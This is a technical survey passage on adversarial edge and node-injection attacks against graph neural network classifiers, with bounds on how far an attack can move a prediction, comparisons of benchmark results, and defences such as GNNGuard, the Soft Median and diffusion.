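The output of *t* is the average of the features, weighted by these shares. It moves furthest when the nodes that gain influence and the nodes that lose it have opposite features of length *B*, and the distance is then 2*B* times the share transferred between them. For *a*–*f* this is 2/15 of *B*, or 0.133*B*, which equals the formula's limit. For *t*–*f* it is 0.458*B*, well below the formula's limit of 0.625*B*. The formula's limit is higher because it allows the new neighbour to have any first-layer state, while a third of the state of *f* comes from *t* itself.

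Linking *t* to a better-connected node gets closer to the limit. If *t* links to a hub with a hundred links to nodes outside *t*'s field, the nodes this adds to the field have 31% of the influence and can change the output by up to 0.620*B*. A newly created account with no other links would have 19% and could change it by up to 0.375*B*.

The symmetric normalisation seems to favour the opposite choice. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, analyse a one-layer GCN, in which a new link between *t* and *u* has weight

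$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(\deg(t)+1)(\deg(u)+1)}}$$

They conclude that, among otherwise equally harmful partners, those of lower degree do more harm. For *t*, the weight is 0.289 if the partner is *f* and 0.050 if it is the hub. They also show that, among partners of equal degree, those least similar to the target have the most effect, and they rank possible links by the product of weight and dissimilarity.

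The preference for low degree may not hold with two layers, because a hub also passes on its neighbours' features. If each of the hub's hundred neighbours has no other links, each has a weight of 0.0035 at *t*. Together they have 0.35, compared with 0.013 for the hub itself and 0.26 for *f* and *e* together. The hub is therefore a poor partner if its neighbours belong to many classes and a good one if they all belong to the class the attacker wants.

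### When a prediction is safe

We can turn the limits on movement into guarantees by comparing them with the classification margin. The margin has to be in raw scores, before the softmax, because those scores are linear in the output $z_t$. Let $w_c$ be the column of *W* for the correct class and $w_{c'}$ the column for a wrong one. The difference between the two scores is $z_t \cdot (w_c - w_{c'})$. If $z_t$ moves by at most $\delta$, this difference changes by at most $\delta\,\lVert w_c - w_{c'}\rVert$. The prediction cannot change if, for every wrong class, the original difference is larger than this bound.

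In the earlier example, *t* has probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the score difference between the top two classes is ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.69. Suppose that *B* times the length of $w_c - w_{c'}$ is 3 for both wrong classes. A new neighbour for *a* can then change the difference by at most 0.40, which is too little to change the prediction. A new neighbour for *t* can change the difference by up to 1.88, so the bound no longer guarantees that the prediction will stay the same. An attack may still be impossible, since the graph may contain no node with suitable features.

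Word features have no negative entries, so two averages of them differ by at most $\sqrt2\,B$ instead of $2B$, which reduces every limit by 29%. Here the limit for a direct addition falls to 1.33, which is still too high to protect *t*.

For direct additions, the limit depends only on the target's degree. It is 0.889*B* for a node with one link, 0.625*B* for *t*, 0.181*B* for a node with ten links and 0.020*B* for a node with a hundred. Low-degree nodes are therefore the most exposed, and Fang and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their one-layer GCN. New accounts and newly published papers are typically among these nodes.

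High degree protects a node only if the attacker's budget doesn't grow with it. If the attacker adds *r* neighbours to *t*, the same derivation gives

$$\lVert z'_t - z_t\rVert \;\le\; 2B\left(\frac{r}{\deg(t)+r} + \frac{r}{(\deg(t)+r)^2}\right)$$

Zügner and colleagues set the budget at the target's number of links plus two, so new neighbours can always outnumber the old ones. This allows four additions at *t*, with a limit of 1.31*B*. A node with a hundred links gets 102 additions, and its limit is still 1.01*B*, although a single addition could hardly affect that node.

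An attacker who cannot change the target's own links is more tightly limited. However many nodes the attacker connects to *a*, that neighbour still has only a third of the weight in the last layer, so the output of *t* moves by at most 0.667*B*. If the attacker connects four outside nodes to *a* and *b*, the best split is two each, which moves the output by at most 0.556*B*, less than the limit for a single new link at *t*.

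### ReLU and trained weights

The reach rule holds for any fixed weights and with ReLU between the layers, since the proof only compares identical states. If neither end of a changed edge is close enough to *t*, the output of *t* doesn't change at all.

The limits on the size of the effect also still hold, but they are much weaker. The norms of the weight matrices enter as factors, as they do in the sensitivity bounds, so for a two-layer mean network the earlier limits are multiplied by $\lVert W^{(0)}\rVert\,\lVert W^{(1)}\rVert$.

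The combined stretch equals this product only if both matrices stretch the same direction as much as they can, which trained matrices need not do. Suppose one matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 5 and leaves the second unchanged, and the other does the reverse. Together they stretch every vector by exactly 5, but the product of their norms is 25. A prediction would then need a margin five times larger than necessary to count as safe. The linear surrogate avoids this overestimate because its two matrices combine into one.

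Bounds for the whole graph lose more, because they ignore distance. *ASEHybrid* (2026), which rewires graphs to improve learning, proves that *K* edge edits change the symmetric weight table $\hat A$ by at most

$$\lVert \hat A' - \hat A\rVert \;\le\; C\,\frac{K}{d_{\min}}$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest degree in the graph and *C* depends on how far the largest degree exceeds it. The proof then carries this change through all the layers by way of the weight matrices. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) separates the effect of the edges themselves from the effect of the altered degrees, and its bound for a GCN also depends on the smallest degree.

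Such a bound is the same for an edge next to *t* as for one too far away to affect *t*. A single node with one link also sets $d_{\min}$ to 2 for every node, including those with hundreds of neighbours. In a graph with hubs, *C* may be large as well.

*On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) takes a probabilistic approach and measures the squared change summed over all nodes, with the trained filter held fixed. This total is useful for studying the network's output as a whole, but it can be small even when one node changes a lot.

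For a trained network with ReLU, these formulas will often be too loose to show whether a particular prediction can change. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) instead gives a way to compute the answer for each node, for networks that take sums, maxima or means over neighbours.

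## What targeted attacks show about near and distant changes

To measure how much near and distant changes affect a trained network, researchers usually pick a set of target nodes, attack each one separately, and count how many the network still classifies correctly.

### Direct and influencer attacks in 2018

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on three graphs: Cora-ML, a version of Cora with 2,810 papers and 7,981 links; Citeseer, the citation network from earlier sections; and PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 links. On each of five random splits, they chose 40 targets that the surrogate classified correctly. These were the 10 with the largest margins, the 10 with the smallest, and 20 chosen at random. The total number of edge and feature changes the attacker could make was the target's number of links plus two. After every attack they retrained the network on the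 altered graph, so these are poisoning attacks. In the influencer version, the attacker controlled five random nodes from the target's neighbourhood but not the target itself.

The table gives the share of targets that a GCN classified correctly. In the random attack, every change links the target to a random node of another class.

| | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 90% | 88% | 93% |
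| Nettack, direct | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Random new links at the target | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Nettack, influencer | 67% | 62% | 86% |

Adding random links at the target did slightly more damage on Cora-ML and Citeseer than carefully chosen changes elsewhere in the graph, and far more on PolBlogs.

Influencer attacks probably did so little on PolBlogs because it is much denser than Cora-ML. Its blogs have 27 links on average, while papers in Cora-ML have fewer than six. Suppose the attacker's five nodes are all direct neighbours of a target with the average number of links. Under the mean normalisation, they have 75% of the last-layer weight on Cora-ML and 18% on PolBlogs. Even full control of their states would leave more than four fifths of the PolBlogs target's average unchanged.

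Zügner and colleagues also limited how much of the graph the attacker could see. They grew a subgraph of Cora outward from the target, one hop at a time, then trained the surrogate and planned the attack on that subgraph alone. Direct attacks still worked well with 10% of the graph, while influencer attacks needed 75% of the graph and more changes.

Locality explains why seeing 10% of the graph can be enough. In Cora, that is 281 papers, and the average paper has only about 37 within two hops, so the attacker would normally see everything the prediction depended on. The influencer attacker sees all this too, so the extra 65% must help in some other way. A larger piece of the graph gives a more accurate surrogate and more possible partners for new links. Both probably matter more when each change moves the output only a little and the attacker can't waste any.

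### Larger and denser graphs

Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with SGA, their subgraph attack, on graphs as large as the Reddit dataset. They attacked 1,000 random test nodes per graph, again allowed as many changes as the target had links, and retrained the network afterwards. Their influencer attacker controlled all of the target's direct neighbours.

The next table shows how often a GCN was right. The last column divides Chen and colleagues' two-hop counts by their one-hop counts, as a rough measure of how many links a typical neighbour has.

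| Graph | Clean | Random changes at the target | SGA, direct | SGA, influencer | Two-hop nodes per one-hop node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.6% | 63.6% | 3.8% | 38.5% | 4 |
| Cora | 83.5% | 68.8% | 2.1% | 56.2% | 7 |
| PubMed | 86.5% | 78.2% | 2.0% | 70.7% | 10 |
| Reddit | 93.6% | 89.4% | 5.4% | 83.6% | 108 |

Direct attacks worked almost everywhere, but influencer attacks were weaker on graphs where the neighbours had more links. Influencer attacks removed 46% of the correct predictions on Citeseer, 33% on Cora, 18% on PubMed and 11% on Reddit. We would expect this order from the formulas for edge changes, because a new link at a neighbour has less effect when that neighbour already has many links. But the four graphs also differ in their classes and features, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

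A simplified graph shows how large the effect can be. Let every node have *d* links, and let the attacker make *d* additions under the mean normalisation. If all of them go to the target, the new neighbours get $d/(2d+1)$ of the last-layer weight, which is close to half for any *d*. If each of the target's neighbours gets one new link instead, the new nodes together have a weight of

$$\frac{d}{(d+1)(d+2)}$$

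at the target. That is 13% when *d* is 4 and 1% when *d* is 100. A budget that grows with degree therefore keeps direct attacks strong on dense graphs but doesn't rescue influencer attacks.

The architecture also affects how much an attack lowers accuracy. GraphSAGE, the network of Hamilton and colleagues, correctly classified 30.6% of its PubMed targets under direct attack and 82.6% under influencer attack, compared with 86.1% on the clean graph. Li and colleagues think its architecture helps because it joins a node's own state to the neighbours' message instead of averaging the two. Their attacks change only edges, so the node's own features reach the next layer intact.

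Influencer attacks do have the advantage of being harder to notice. Li and colleagues measured how much each attack changed the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree. On Citeseer, SGA's influencer attacks changed it half as much as its direct attacks did.

They also varied the subgraph's radius from one to four hops on Citeseer and Cora. Two hops worked best against a GCN and the linear network, while one or three worked better against some other architectures. The radius also sets the number of layers in the surrogate, so the radius-three attack may have been weaker against a GCN because its three-layer surrogate imitated a two-layer network badly. Its results against a GCN are weak evidence of how useful edges at the third hop would be against a deeper network.

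### The subgraph or the surrogate

SGA did about as well as Nettack, which looks at the whole graph. On PubMed, the GCN still classified 3.4% of the target nodes correctly after Nettack's direct attacks and 72.0% after its influencer attacks. Geisler and colleagues, however, beat SGA with PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent), which searches random blocks of possible edges. PR-BCD doesn't limit its search to a subgraph, and it uses the attacked network's gradients instead of a surrogate's.

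They compared the two attacks on a GCN and on SGC, the same kind of linear network as SGA's surrogate. The table shows the success rates without retraining, for budgets of one quarter and one half of the target's links. Arxiv is a citation graph of about 169,000 computer science papers.

| Graph and budget | GCN, PR-BCD | GCN, SGA | SGC, PR-BCD | SGC, SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, quarter | 38% | 36% | 45% | 37% |
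| Cora-ML, half | 65% | 51% | 57% | 43% |
| Citeseer, quarter | 42% | 34% | 39% | 35% |
| Citeseer, half | 66% | 50% | 62% | 55% |
| Arxiv, quarter | 92% | 58% | 91% | 83% |
| Arxiv, half | 100% | 90% | 97% | 94% |

Geisler and colleagues suggest that PR-BCD is stronger because it may change edges outside the subgraph. They also take the large gap on the GCN as a sign that attacking the network directly beats attacking a surrogate.

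By the reach rule, though, PR-BCD's changes can affect the target's prediction only if at least one of them has an end close to the target. PR-BCD has more choice than SGA mainly in the far end of a new link, for which SGA considers only a short list of candidates. So PR-BCD's advantage over SGA is not evidence that distant edges matter to a GCN.

SGA's surrogate seems to account for a good part of the gap. Averaged over the six rows of the table, PR-BCD leads by 14 points against the GCN but by only 7 against SGC, which has the same architecture as the surrogate. The remaining 7 points could come from SGA's short list of partners or from the way it makes one change at a time and never undoes it. Retraining the network after the attack also narrows the gap, and on Citeseer with the quarter budget, SGA slightly beat PR-BCD against the retrained GCN, 54% to 53%.

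Later evidence is mixed. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, the version of PR-BCD that ran on Arxiv also had to use a surrogate, and SGA beat it at every budget. SGA fooled a GCN on 37% of targets with one change and 59% with five, compared with 23% and 39% for PR-BCD. PR-BCD could still choose edges anywhere, so this freedom can't have been its main strength. But on smaller graphs in the same benchmark, PR-BCD with a surrogate differed only marginally from PR-BCD adapted to the attacked network, which suggests that adaptation wasn't its main strength. Settling the matter would require running both attacks with the same gradients and the same list of possible edges.

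### One edge change against a tuned network

By 2026 there were many attacks, but their inventors had tested them under different conditions. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* reruns seven of them under one procedure: Nettack, SGA, PR-BCD, three others that rely on gradients or a surrogate (FGA, PGD and GOttack), and a deliberately naive baseline. The six datasets are Cora, Citeseer, PubMed, Arxiv, and two networks of Wikipedia pages, Chameleon and Squirrel, where linked pages often belong to different classes.

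The procedure took 453,461 training runs, 354,501 of them to tune the networks. Earlier studies often attacked a network with fixed settings, whereas the benchmark tunes both the attacked network and the surrogate on clean data, as someone deploying a network would. It repeats every test on five random splits with three runs each, except on the largest graph. The attacks target only nodes that the network classifies correctly, and each attack can change one to five edges, regardless of the target's degree.

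With one edge change and no retraining, the six serious attacks made a GCN misclassify 26% to 32% of the target nodes on Cora, 23% to 35% on Citeseer and 30% to 36% on PubMed. Results on Cora varied by about four percentage points between runs, so the ranking of the attacks there means little. Retraining on the altered graph raised the range on Cora to 29% to 33%.

The naive baseline randomly decides whether to add or remove an edge at the target. When it adds one, it draws a random sample of nodes and connects the target to the one with the most links. It trains no surrogate and computes no gradients, yet it reached 13% on Cora, 15% on Citeseer and 11% on PubMed. A near change therefore does some damage even when the attacker knows almost nothing about the network, and on Cora choosing the edge well roughly doubles that damage.

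Direct attacks in 2018 fooled the GCN on nearly every target, but the attacker could make eight changes when targeting an average Cora-ML paper. In the benchmark, the misclassification rate also rises with the number of changes allowed, from 28% with one to 52% with five, averaged over the three citation networks, four types of undefended network and all seven attacks.

Compared with fixed settings, tuning changed misclassification rates by between −16 and +19 points, and by 5 on average. Tuned networks were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, and sometimes harder on PubMed. GraphSAGE was again the hardest undefended network to attack.

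### How the choice of targets changes the result

Earlier studies usually followed Nettack in choosing nodes with large margins, nodes with small margins and random nodes as targets. This selection tends to miss nodes with many links, because most graphs have few of them. The benchmark instead uses 50 targets per run: the 10 nodes with the most links, the 10 with the fewest, 10 with the largest margins, 10 with the smallest, and 10 random ones.

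Choosing some targets by degree reduced attack success rates by about 10 percentage points on average, with drops of about 7 points on Cora and Citeseer and 15 on PubMed. The largest reported drop was 26 points, for PR-BCD against a GCN on PubMed with three changes. Across the attacks, the misclassification rate for the highest-degree targets was 5% to 28%, even after retraining on the altered graph.

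The decline with degree is steep. These figures are averages over Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD and over four types of undefended network, without retraining.

| Links of the target | Misclassified on Cora | Misclassified on Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 8 | 50% | 26% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 12 | 47% | 19% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |

The rise at 12 links on Cora is probably noise, because few papers have that many links and the standard deviation there is 41 points. Otherwise the figures follow the limits for the linear model, in which the maximum effect of one new neighbour shrinks roughly in proportion as the target's degree grows.

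This pattern was hidden in the 2018 experiment by Zügner and colleagues because their attack budget grew with the target's degree, which cancels most of the protection that many links give. Direct attacks left 0.3% of the targets with one to five links correctly classified, against 5% of those with more than a hundred.

Earlier results were inflated in one sense, but the size of the correction depends on which nodes are of interest. The 1,000 random targets of Li and colleagues give a fair estimate for a typical node, which has few links. In the benchmark, a fifth of the targets are the best-connected nodes in the graph. Including them understates the risk to a typical node, though the lowest-degree and smallest-margin targets push the average back up. The high-degree results are more relevant to protecting a payment network's largest merchants, and the low-degree results to protecting new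 accounts.

The Wikipedia graphs show that degree alone is an unreliable guide to robustness. Squirrel's pages have dozens of links on average, yet changing a single edge with PR-BCD made a GCN misclassify 70% of the targets, compared with 2% for Nettack. The benchmark doesn't explain why single changes succeed on such a dense graph. Small margins could be one cause, since averaging over neighbours of other classes separates the classes poorly. Symmetric normalisation could be another. If a page has 80 links, all to pages with 80 links, then a new link to a page with only one other link gets about five times the weight of an old one.

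### One new node with one edge

An attacker who can't change existing edges may still be able to add a node, for example by opening a new account. In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) let the attacker add one node with one edge after training. When the node's features and edge were optimised separately for each target, a GCN misclassified 100% of nodes on Reddit, 98.6% on a graph of products that Amazon customers buy together, and 95.0% on Citeseer. These rates include nodes the GCN already misclassified before the attack, which made up 8%, 21% and 22% of the respective test sets.

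This is consistent with the idea that a small change has a limited effect, because the new node is always within two hops of the target. The attack may link it only to the target or to one of the target's direct neighbours.

The graphs were also much sparser than the originals. Tao and colleagues took a random sample of Reddit posts and kept the largest connected piece, which has 10,004 posts with an average of 3.7 links each, compared with about 100 in the full graph. Under the mean normalisation, a new neighbour gets about 18% of the last-layer weight at a post with 3.7 links and 1% at a post with 100. The Reddit result is therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work on the full graph.

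The attacker also chooses the new node's features, and this choice matters at least as much as the edge. In a baseline attack, Tao and colleagues copied the features of a random existing node and linked the new node to the target or one of its neighbours at random. On Reddit, each of the three networks they tested misclassified at most about 11% of targets under this attack, barely more than without it.

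Their optimised features only have to stay between the smallest and largest values in the data. A node with hundreds of entries at these extremes can have a feature vector far longer than any real node's. The limits on edge changes depend on *B*, the greatest length of a feature vector, so an attacker who can raise *B* can have a larger effect with the same influence share. Citeseer's features are words that are either present or absent, so an attacker has less room to lengthen the vector. When the new paper could have as many words as the wordiest real one, the attack reached 95%. With an average number of words it reached 87%, though on a smaller set of targets.

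The same reasoning applies when the attacker changes one existing node. Tao and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which Finkelshtein and colleagues altered one node's features so that the network misclassified a different node. Against a trained GCN with *k* layers, this can work only if the altered node is within *k* hops of the target. Within that range, each unit of change has less effect from farther away, but a larger change can make up for it. In the two-layer example network with mean normalisation, *c* has 3/36 of the influence on *t*, and *t* itself has 13/36. An attacker at *c* therefore has to change the features 4.3 times as much as an attacker at *t* for the same effect on the output of *t*. A check that rejects unusual feature values would hinder the distant attacker more.

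A larger receptive field doesn't always make injection easier. Tao and colleagues also trained a network to produce the new node's features and edge without a fresh optimisation for each target. On Citeseer, this attack fooled a GCN on 86% of targets but APPNP on only 41%. APPNP spreads class scores over many steps, much as PageRank does, and they suggest that limiting the new edge to the target and its neighbours is too narrow for a network with so many steps. APPNP's restarts may matter too, because they keep returning weight to the target's own features.

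### Choosing attacker nodes by their influence

The attacks described so far start from a target and look for effective changes near it. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, instead consider an attacker who wants to cause as many errors as possible across the whole graph. The attacker sees the graph but not the model's weights or predictions, and can alter the features of only a few nodes. Nodes with very many links are off limits, because celebrity accounts, for example, are hard to hijack. The attacker has to choose which of the remaining nodes to alter.

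The random-walk theorem of Xu and colleagues gives an answer that needs no access to the network. Ma and colleagues prove that, under its assumptions and some others about the labels, the expected first-order increase in the classification loss from altering node *i* is proportional to

$$I_i = \sum_j (\hat M^k)_{ji}$$

This score adds up the influence of node *i* on every node *j* in the graph. Random walk column sum (RWCS) is the strategy of choosing the nodes with the highest scores.

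For a two-layer network on the example graph, the scores are 1.40 for *a*, 1.13 for *t*, 1.11 for *e*, 1.05 for *c*, 0.81 for *f*, 0.78 for *b* and 0.73 for *d*. They add up to seven because there are seven nodes and the influences on each node's prediction sum to one. Node *a* is the best choice for damaging the whole graph, but *b* is a better choice for an attacker targeting only *t*'s prediction, because it has more influence on *t*.

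In experiments, altering the high-scoring nodes raised the loss substantially, and over a wide range the loss grew in proportion to the size of the feature change. This is more systematic evidence that the random-walk theorem holds in trained networks than a visual comparison of heat maps. But the number of misclassified nodes stopped rising once the feature change passed a certain size.

Ma and colleagues trace this to diminishing returns. Once the feature changes are strong enough, altering one node can often flip a prediction, and altering a second node that affects the same predictions adds little. They therefore pick nodes one at a time and correct the scores for the nodes already chosen, which raised the misclassification rate significantly on three datasets.

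Geisler and colleagues found a similar problem with edge changes. When they maximised the average loss over a whole graph, the attack used much of its budget on nodes that the network already misclassified, so the loss rose but accuracy hardly fell. They switched to a loss that favours nodes close to the boundary between classes and levels off once a node is clearly misclassified.

Even with the better loss, attacks on a whole graph need many changes. On Cora-ML, edge changes equal to 10% of the graph's edge count reduced a GCN's accuracy from 83% to between 62% and 66%, depending on the attack. On Products, changes equal to about 2% of the edge count, or more than a million edges, brought accuracy below 60%, about the level of a network that ignores the graph.

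## Defences that act on the target's neighbourhood

A change to the graph can alter a prediction only through the averages that produce it. In the example graph, an attack can reach *t* only by adding a new member to *t*'s own average or by altering the state of *a* or *b*. A defence can therefore change how the averages are computed, without working out which edges are false. It can give less weight to neighbours that look out of place, replace the mean with an average that a few odd values cannot move, or spread the weight over more nodes so that each one counts for less.

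### Filtering edges by similarity

Attacks on citation networks tend to link papers that have little in common, because a dissimilar neighbour moves the average furthest. Before training, Jaccard-GCN removes every edge whose two ends have a Jaccard similarity below some threshold (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*). For two papers, this similarity is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that occur in either. If *t* and *b* have ten words each and share four, their similarity is 4/16, or 0.25. If *t* and *f* share no words, their similarity is zero, so Jaccard-GCN removes an added edge *t*–*f* at any positive threshold.

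GNNGuard applies the same idea inside the network. In every layer it compares the current states of linked nodes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It then reduces the weight of dissimilar neighbours or drops them, and carries part of each layer's weights over to the next so that edges don't vanish abruptly. Suppose *t* has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.8 with *a*, 0.6 with *b* and 0.1 with a newly linked *f*. An ordinary mean gives *f* a weight of 25%, while weights proportional to similarity, a simplified form of GNNGuard's rule, give it 4%.

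A short calculation shows what a filter can gain. Let *n* be the number of nodes in the average at *t*, counting *t* itself, and let *m* be that average. A new neighbour with state $x_u$ moves it by $(x_u - m)/(n+1)$. If the filter admits only states within a distance *r* of $x_t$, then $x_u$ and *m* both lie within *r* of $x_t$, so the average moves by at most

$$\frac{2r}{n+1}$$

Without the filter, the greatest feature length *B* replaces *r* in the limit. Filtering therefore helps most when genuine neighbours closely resemble each other, because *r* can then be small without cutting real edges.

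The filter still lets through any node of the wrong class that resembles the target, and it cannot restore an edge that the attacker has deleted. It doesn't help much if the attacker can edit features too. The opening example of an attack in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) both adds a link to the target node and changes its features. Of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues examined, only one came with any discussion of feature changes.

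### An average that outliers cannot move

A mean has no protection against extreme values, because one sufficiently extreme neighbour can move it anywhere. The median of a list of numbers does not have this problem. Geisler and colleagues built a smooth version of it, the *Soft Median*, that a network can train through. It first takes the ordinary median of each entry of the neighbours' states, which gives a central point $\bar x$. It then averages the states with weights that shrink exponentially with distance from that point:

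$$\mu = \sum_v s_v\,x_v, \qquad s_v = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_v-\bar x\rVert/(T\sqrt d)\big)}{\sum_u \exp\!\big(-\lVert x_u-\bar x\rVert/(T\sqrt d)\big)}$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in a state and *T* is the temperature. The result approaches the state nearest to $\bar x$ as *T* approaches zero, and the mean as *T* grows. For a graph with weighted edges, the method multiplies each $s_v$ by the edge's weight and rescales the products so that their total is unchanged.

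In this example, each node's state is a single number, and a positive average gives the correct class. Node *t* has state 1.0, *a* has 0.8 and *b* has 1.2, and the attacker links *t* to nodes whose state is −5. With *T* = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| New neighbours | Mean | Soft Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.95 |
| 2 | −1.40 | 0.88 |
| 3 | −2.00 | −3.04 |

One new neighbour at −5 turns the mean negative but barely moves the Soft Median, where its weight is about one part in ten trillion. Changing its value to −500 would lower the mean to −124 but make no visible difference to the Soft Median. This protection depends on the temperature. At *T* = 10, a single neighbour at −5 pulls the Soft Median down to 0.05.

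With three new neighbours, half of the six states are false and the Soft Median ends up further from the truth than the mean. This is its *breakdown point*, the smallest share of corrupted values that can move an average arbitrarily far. Geisler and colleagues prove that for *n* values and any finite temperature it equals

$$\frac1n\left\lfloor\frac{n+1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

This tends to one half for large *n*, which they note is the highest possible value. A single corrupted value can move the mean arbitrarily far.

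The theorem can be restated as a number of edge changes. A target with *r* links has *r* + 1 states in its average, including its own. If the attacker adds *j* neighbours and cuts *k* links, the false states make up at least half when *j* ≥ *r* + 1 − *k*, so any mix needs at least *r* + 1 changes. Zügner and colleagues allowed *r* + 2 changes, which is always enough, while a budget of *r*/4 never is. The same count applies to an influencer attack, since an altered *a* is still only one of the three states at *t*.

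A high breakdown point rules out unlimited movement, but it doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, because a target with a small margin may change class after a small shift. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that their defence can give a false sense of robustness.

### Spreading the weight by diffusion

Diffusion replaces a node's short list of neighbours with a longer weighted list, usually taken from personalised PageRank. *Graph diffusion convolution* (GDC) does this to the graph before an ordinary GCN runs on it. PPRGo uses the PageRank scores directly as weights.

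In the example graph, with a restart probability of 0.25, *e* and *f* together have 5% of the PageRank weight at *t*. Adding the edge *t*–*f* raises this by 16 percentage points, to 21%. In the two-layer mean network, the same edge raises their combined weight from 0 to 23%, so diffusion cuts the shift by about a third.

Diffusion makes predictions less local. Deleting *c*–*e* cannot affect *t* in the two-layer mean network, but under diffusion it removes the 5% share that *e* and *f* had, so an attacker has more places from which to make small changes. The diffused graph also has many more edges than the original, so it needs more memory unless the method keeps only the largest scores.

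Geisler and colleagues compared these methods on Cora-ML, with an attack on the whole test set limited to changing a number of edges equal to 10% of the graph's total. They used PR-BCD to design the changes against an undefended GCN, then applied the same changes to every network.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7% | 64.5% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 81.8% | 66.7% |
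| GCN with diffusion (GDC) | 84.2% | 67.4% |
| PPRGo | 82.6% | 70.0% |
| Soft Median with GDC | 82.4% | 75.2% |
| Soft Median with PPRGo | 82.1% | 77.0% |

Diffusion alone recovers 3 to 6 points, and the Soft Median adds 7 or 8 more. On clean data, no network in the table loses more than a point compared with an ordinary GCN, and GDC gains 1.5, though adding the Soft Median to GDC removes that gain. SVD-GCN, which replaces the graph with a simplified approximation, lost more, with a clean accuracy of 78.1%.

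Diffusion may also help the Soft Median by giving it more states to combine. The ordinary average at *t* includes three states, whereas PPRGo's list for one node can hold dozens. PPRGo with the Soft Median was the first defence to run on a graph of 111 million nodes, the citation graph on which Geisler and colleagues had tested their single-target attack. With a budget of a quarter of the target's links, the attack succeeded on about 90% of targets against plain PPRGo and 30% with the Soft Median. On the Products graph, with a budget of half the links, the rates were 90% and 1%. Plain PPRGo already spreads its weights by diffusion, so almost all of this protection came from the robust average.

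With a budget of a quarter of the target's links, new neighbours can make up at most a fifth of the altered neighbourhood, well short of half. Geisler and colleagues also chose only targets whose budget allowed at least one change, so every target at this budget had at least four links. The 30% figure therefore does not cover less connected nodes.

Memory also limited the Soft Median with GDC. A plain three-layer GCN already needs about 30 GB to train on Products, so the defended network needed shorter hidden states than the undefended ones to fit on the same card.

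### Defended networks in the 2026 benchmark

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* also ran its seven attacks against nine defended networks, using the procedure described earlier. The table shows the average percentage of targets that each network misclassified after one edge change, without retraining. A dash marks a missing result, due to an implementation error for Jaccard-GCN and the 120-hour limit for the other two.

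| Network | What it changes | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | nothing | 26.7 | 25.4 | 30.6 | 38.9 | 36.9 |
| GNNGuard | down-weights dissimilar neighbours | 7.4 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| GRAND | trains on randomly altered copies | 16.3 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| RUNG | prunes or down-weights edges with large differences | 18.6 | 18.6 | – | 1.7 | 1.3 |
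| GARNET | rebuilds and prunes the graph | 18.9 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 13.0 | 13.7 |
| Jaccard-GCN | removes dissimilar edges | 20.8 | 19.6 | 28.5 | – | – |
| GCORN | limits how far the weights can stretch a state | 22.3 | 19.5 | – | 18.1 | 15.3 |
| ElasticGNN | tolerates large differences on a few edges | 22.5 | 21.3 | 22.2 | 15.6 | 13.0 |
| NoisyGNN | modifies training | 23.7 | 27.0 | 16.1 | 57.4 | 45.9 |
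| RobustGCN | down-weights uncertain states | 26.8 | 22.0 | 31.4 | 26.3 | 25.0 |

GNNGuard has by far the lowest error rates on the three citation networks. On Cora, it misclassified 6% to 8% of targets, depending on the attack, and 7% to 10% when the network was retrained on the altered graph. Averaged over the three graphs and over evasion and poisoning, it misclassified 5.5% of targets after one change and 17.6% after five. RUNG, the next best, misclassified 18.8% and 33.2%, but its averages exclude PubMed, for which there were no results.

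Most of the other defences improved on a GCN by only a few points. On PubMed, GraphSAGE without any defence had an average rate of 21.8%, better than Jaccard-GCN, ElasticGNN and RobustGCN. NoisyGNN's 16.1% on PubMed looks too good, because two of the seven attacks scored 0% against it at every budget from one to five, which may mean that those attacks didn't run properly. Some defences are also slow to train. On PubMed, RUNG and GCORN each took more than an hour, compared with about four seconds for GNNGuard.

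These rates count only targets that the network classified correctly before the attack, so they leave out any accuracy lost to the defence itself. GNNGuard's 0% on Chameleon, for example, came from pruning every edge of the graph, so that changing edges could not affect any prediction. A network that ignores the graph is equally robust to edge changes, but Kipf and Welling's version of one was far less accurate on Cora than their GCN.

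### Attacks designed against the defence

Tests like these measure how well a defence works against attacks that were not designed for it. An *adaptive attack* is designed with the defence in mind, and many defences have done much worse against one. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences for graph networks and found that almost none had been tested against such an attack. Before running any experiments, they picked seven well-known defences: Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, ProGNN, GRAND, GNNGuard, RGCN (which the benchmark calls RobustGCN), and the Soft Median with GDC. They designed an attack for each, with full knowledge of the network, its weights and its defence.

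The method mostly removes obstacles to the attacker's search. Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between dissimilar nodes, so the attacker considers only edges that the filter would keep. If a defence has a hard cut-off or another step with no usable gradient, the attacker replaces that step with a smooth approximation during the search, then tests the result on the full defence. A first version of the attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour of work, and breaking SVD-GCN took about three days.

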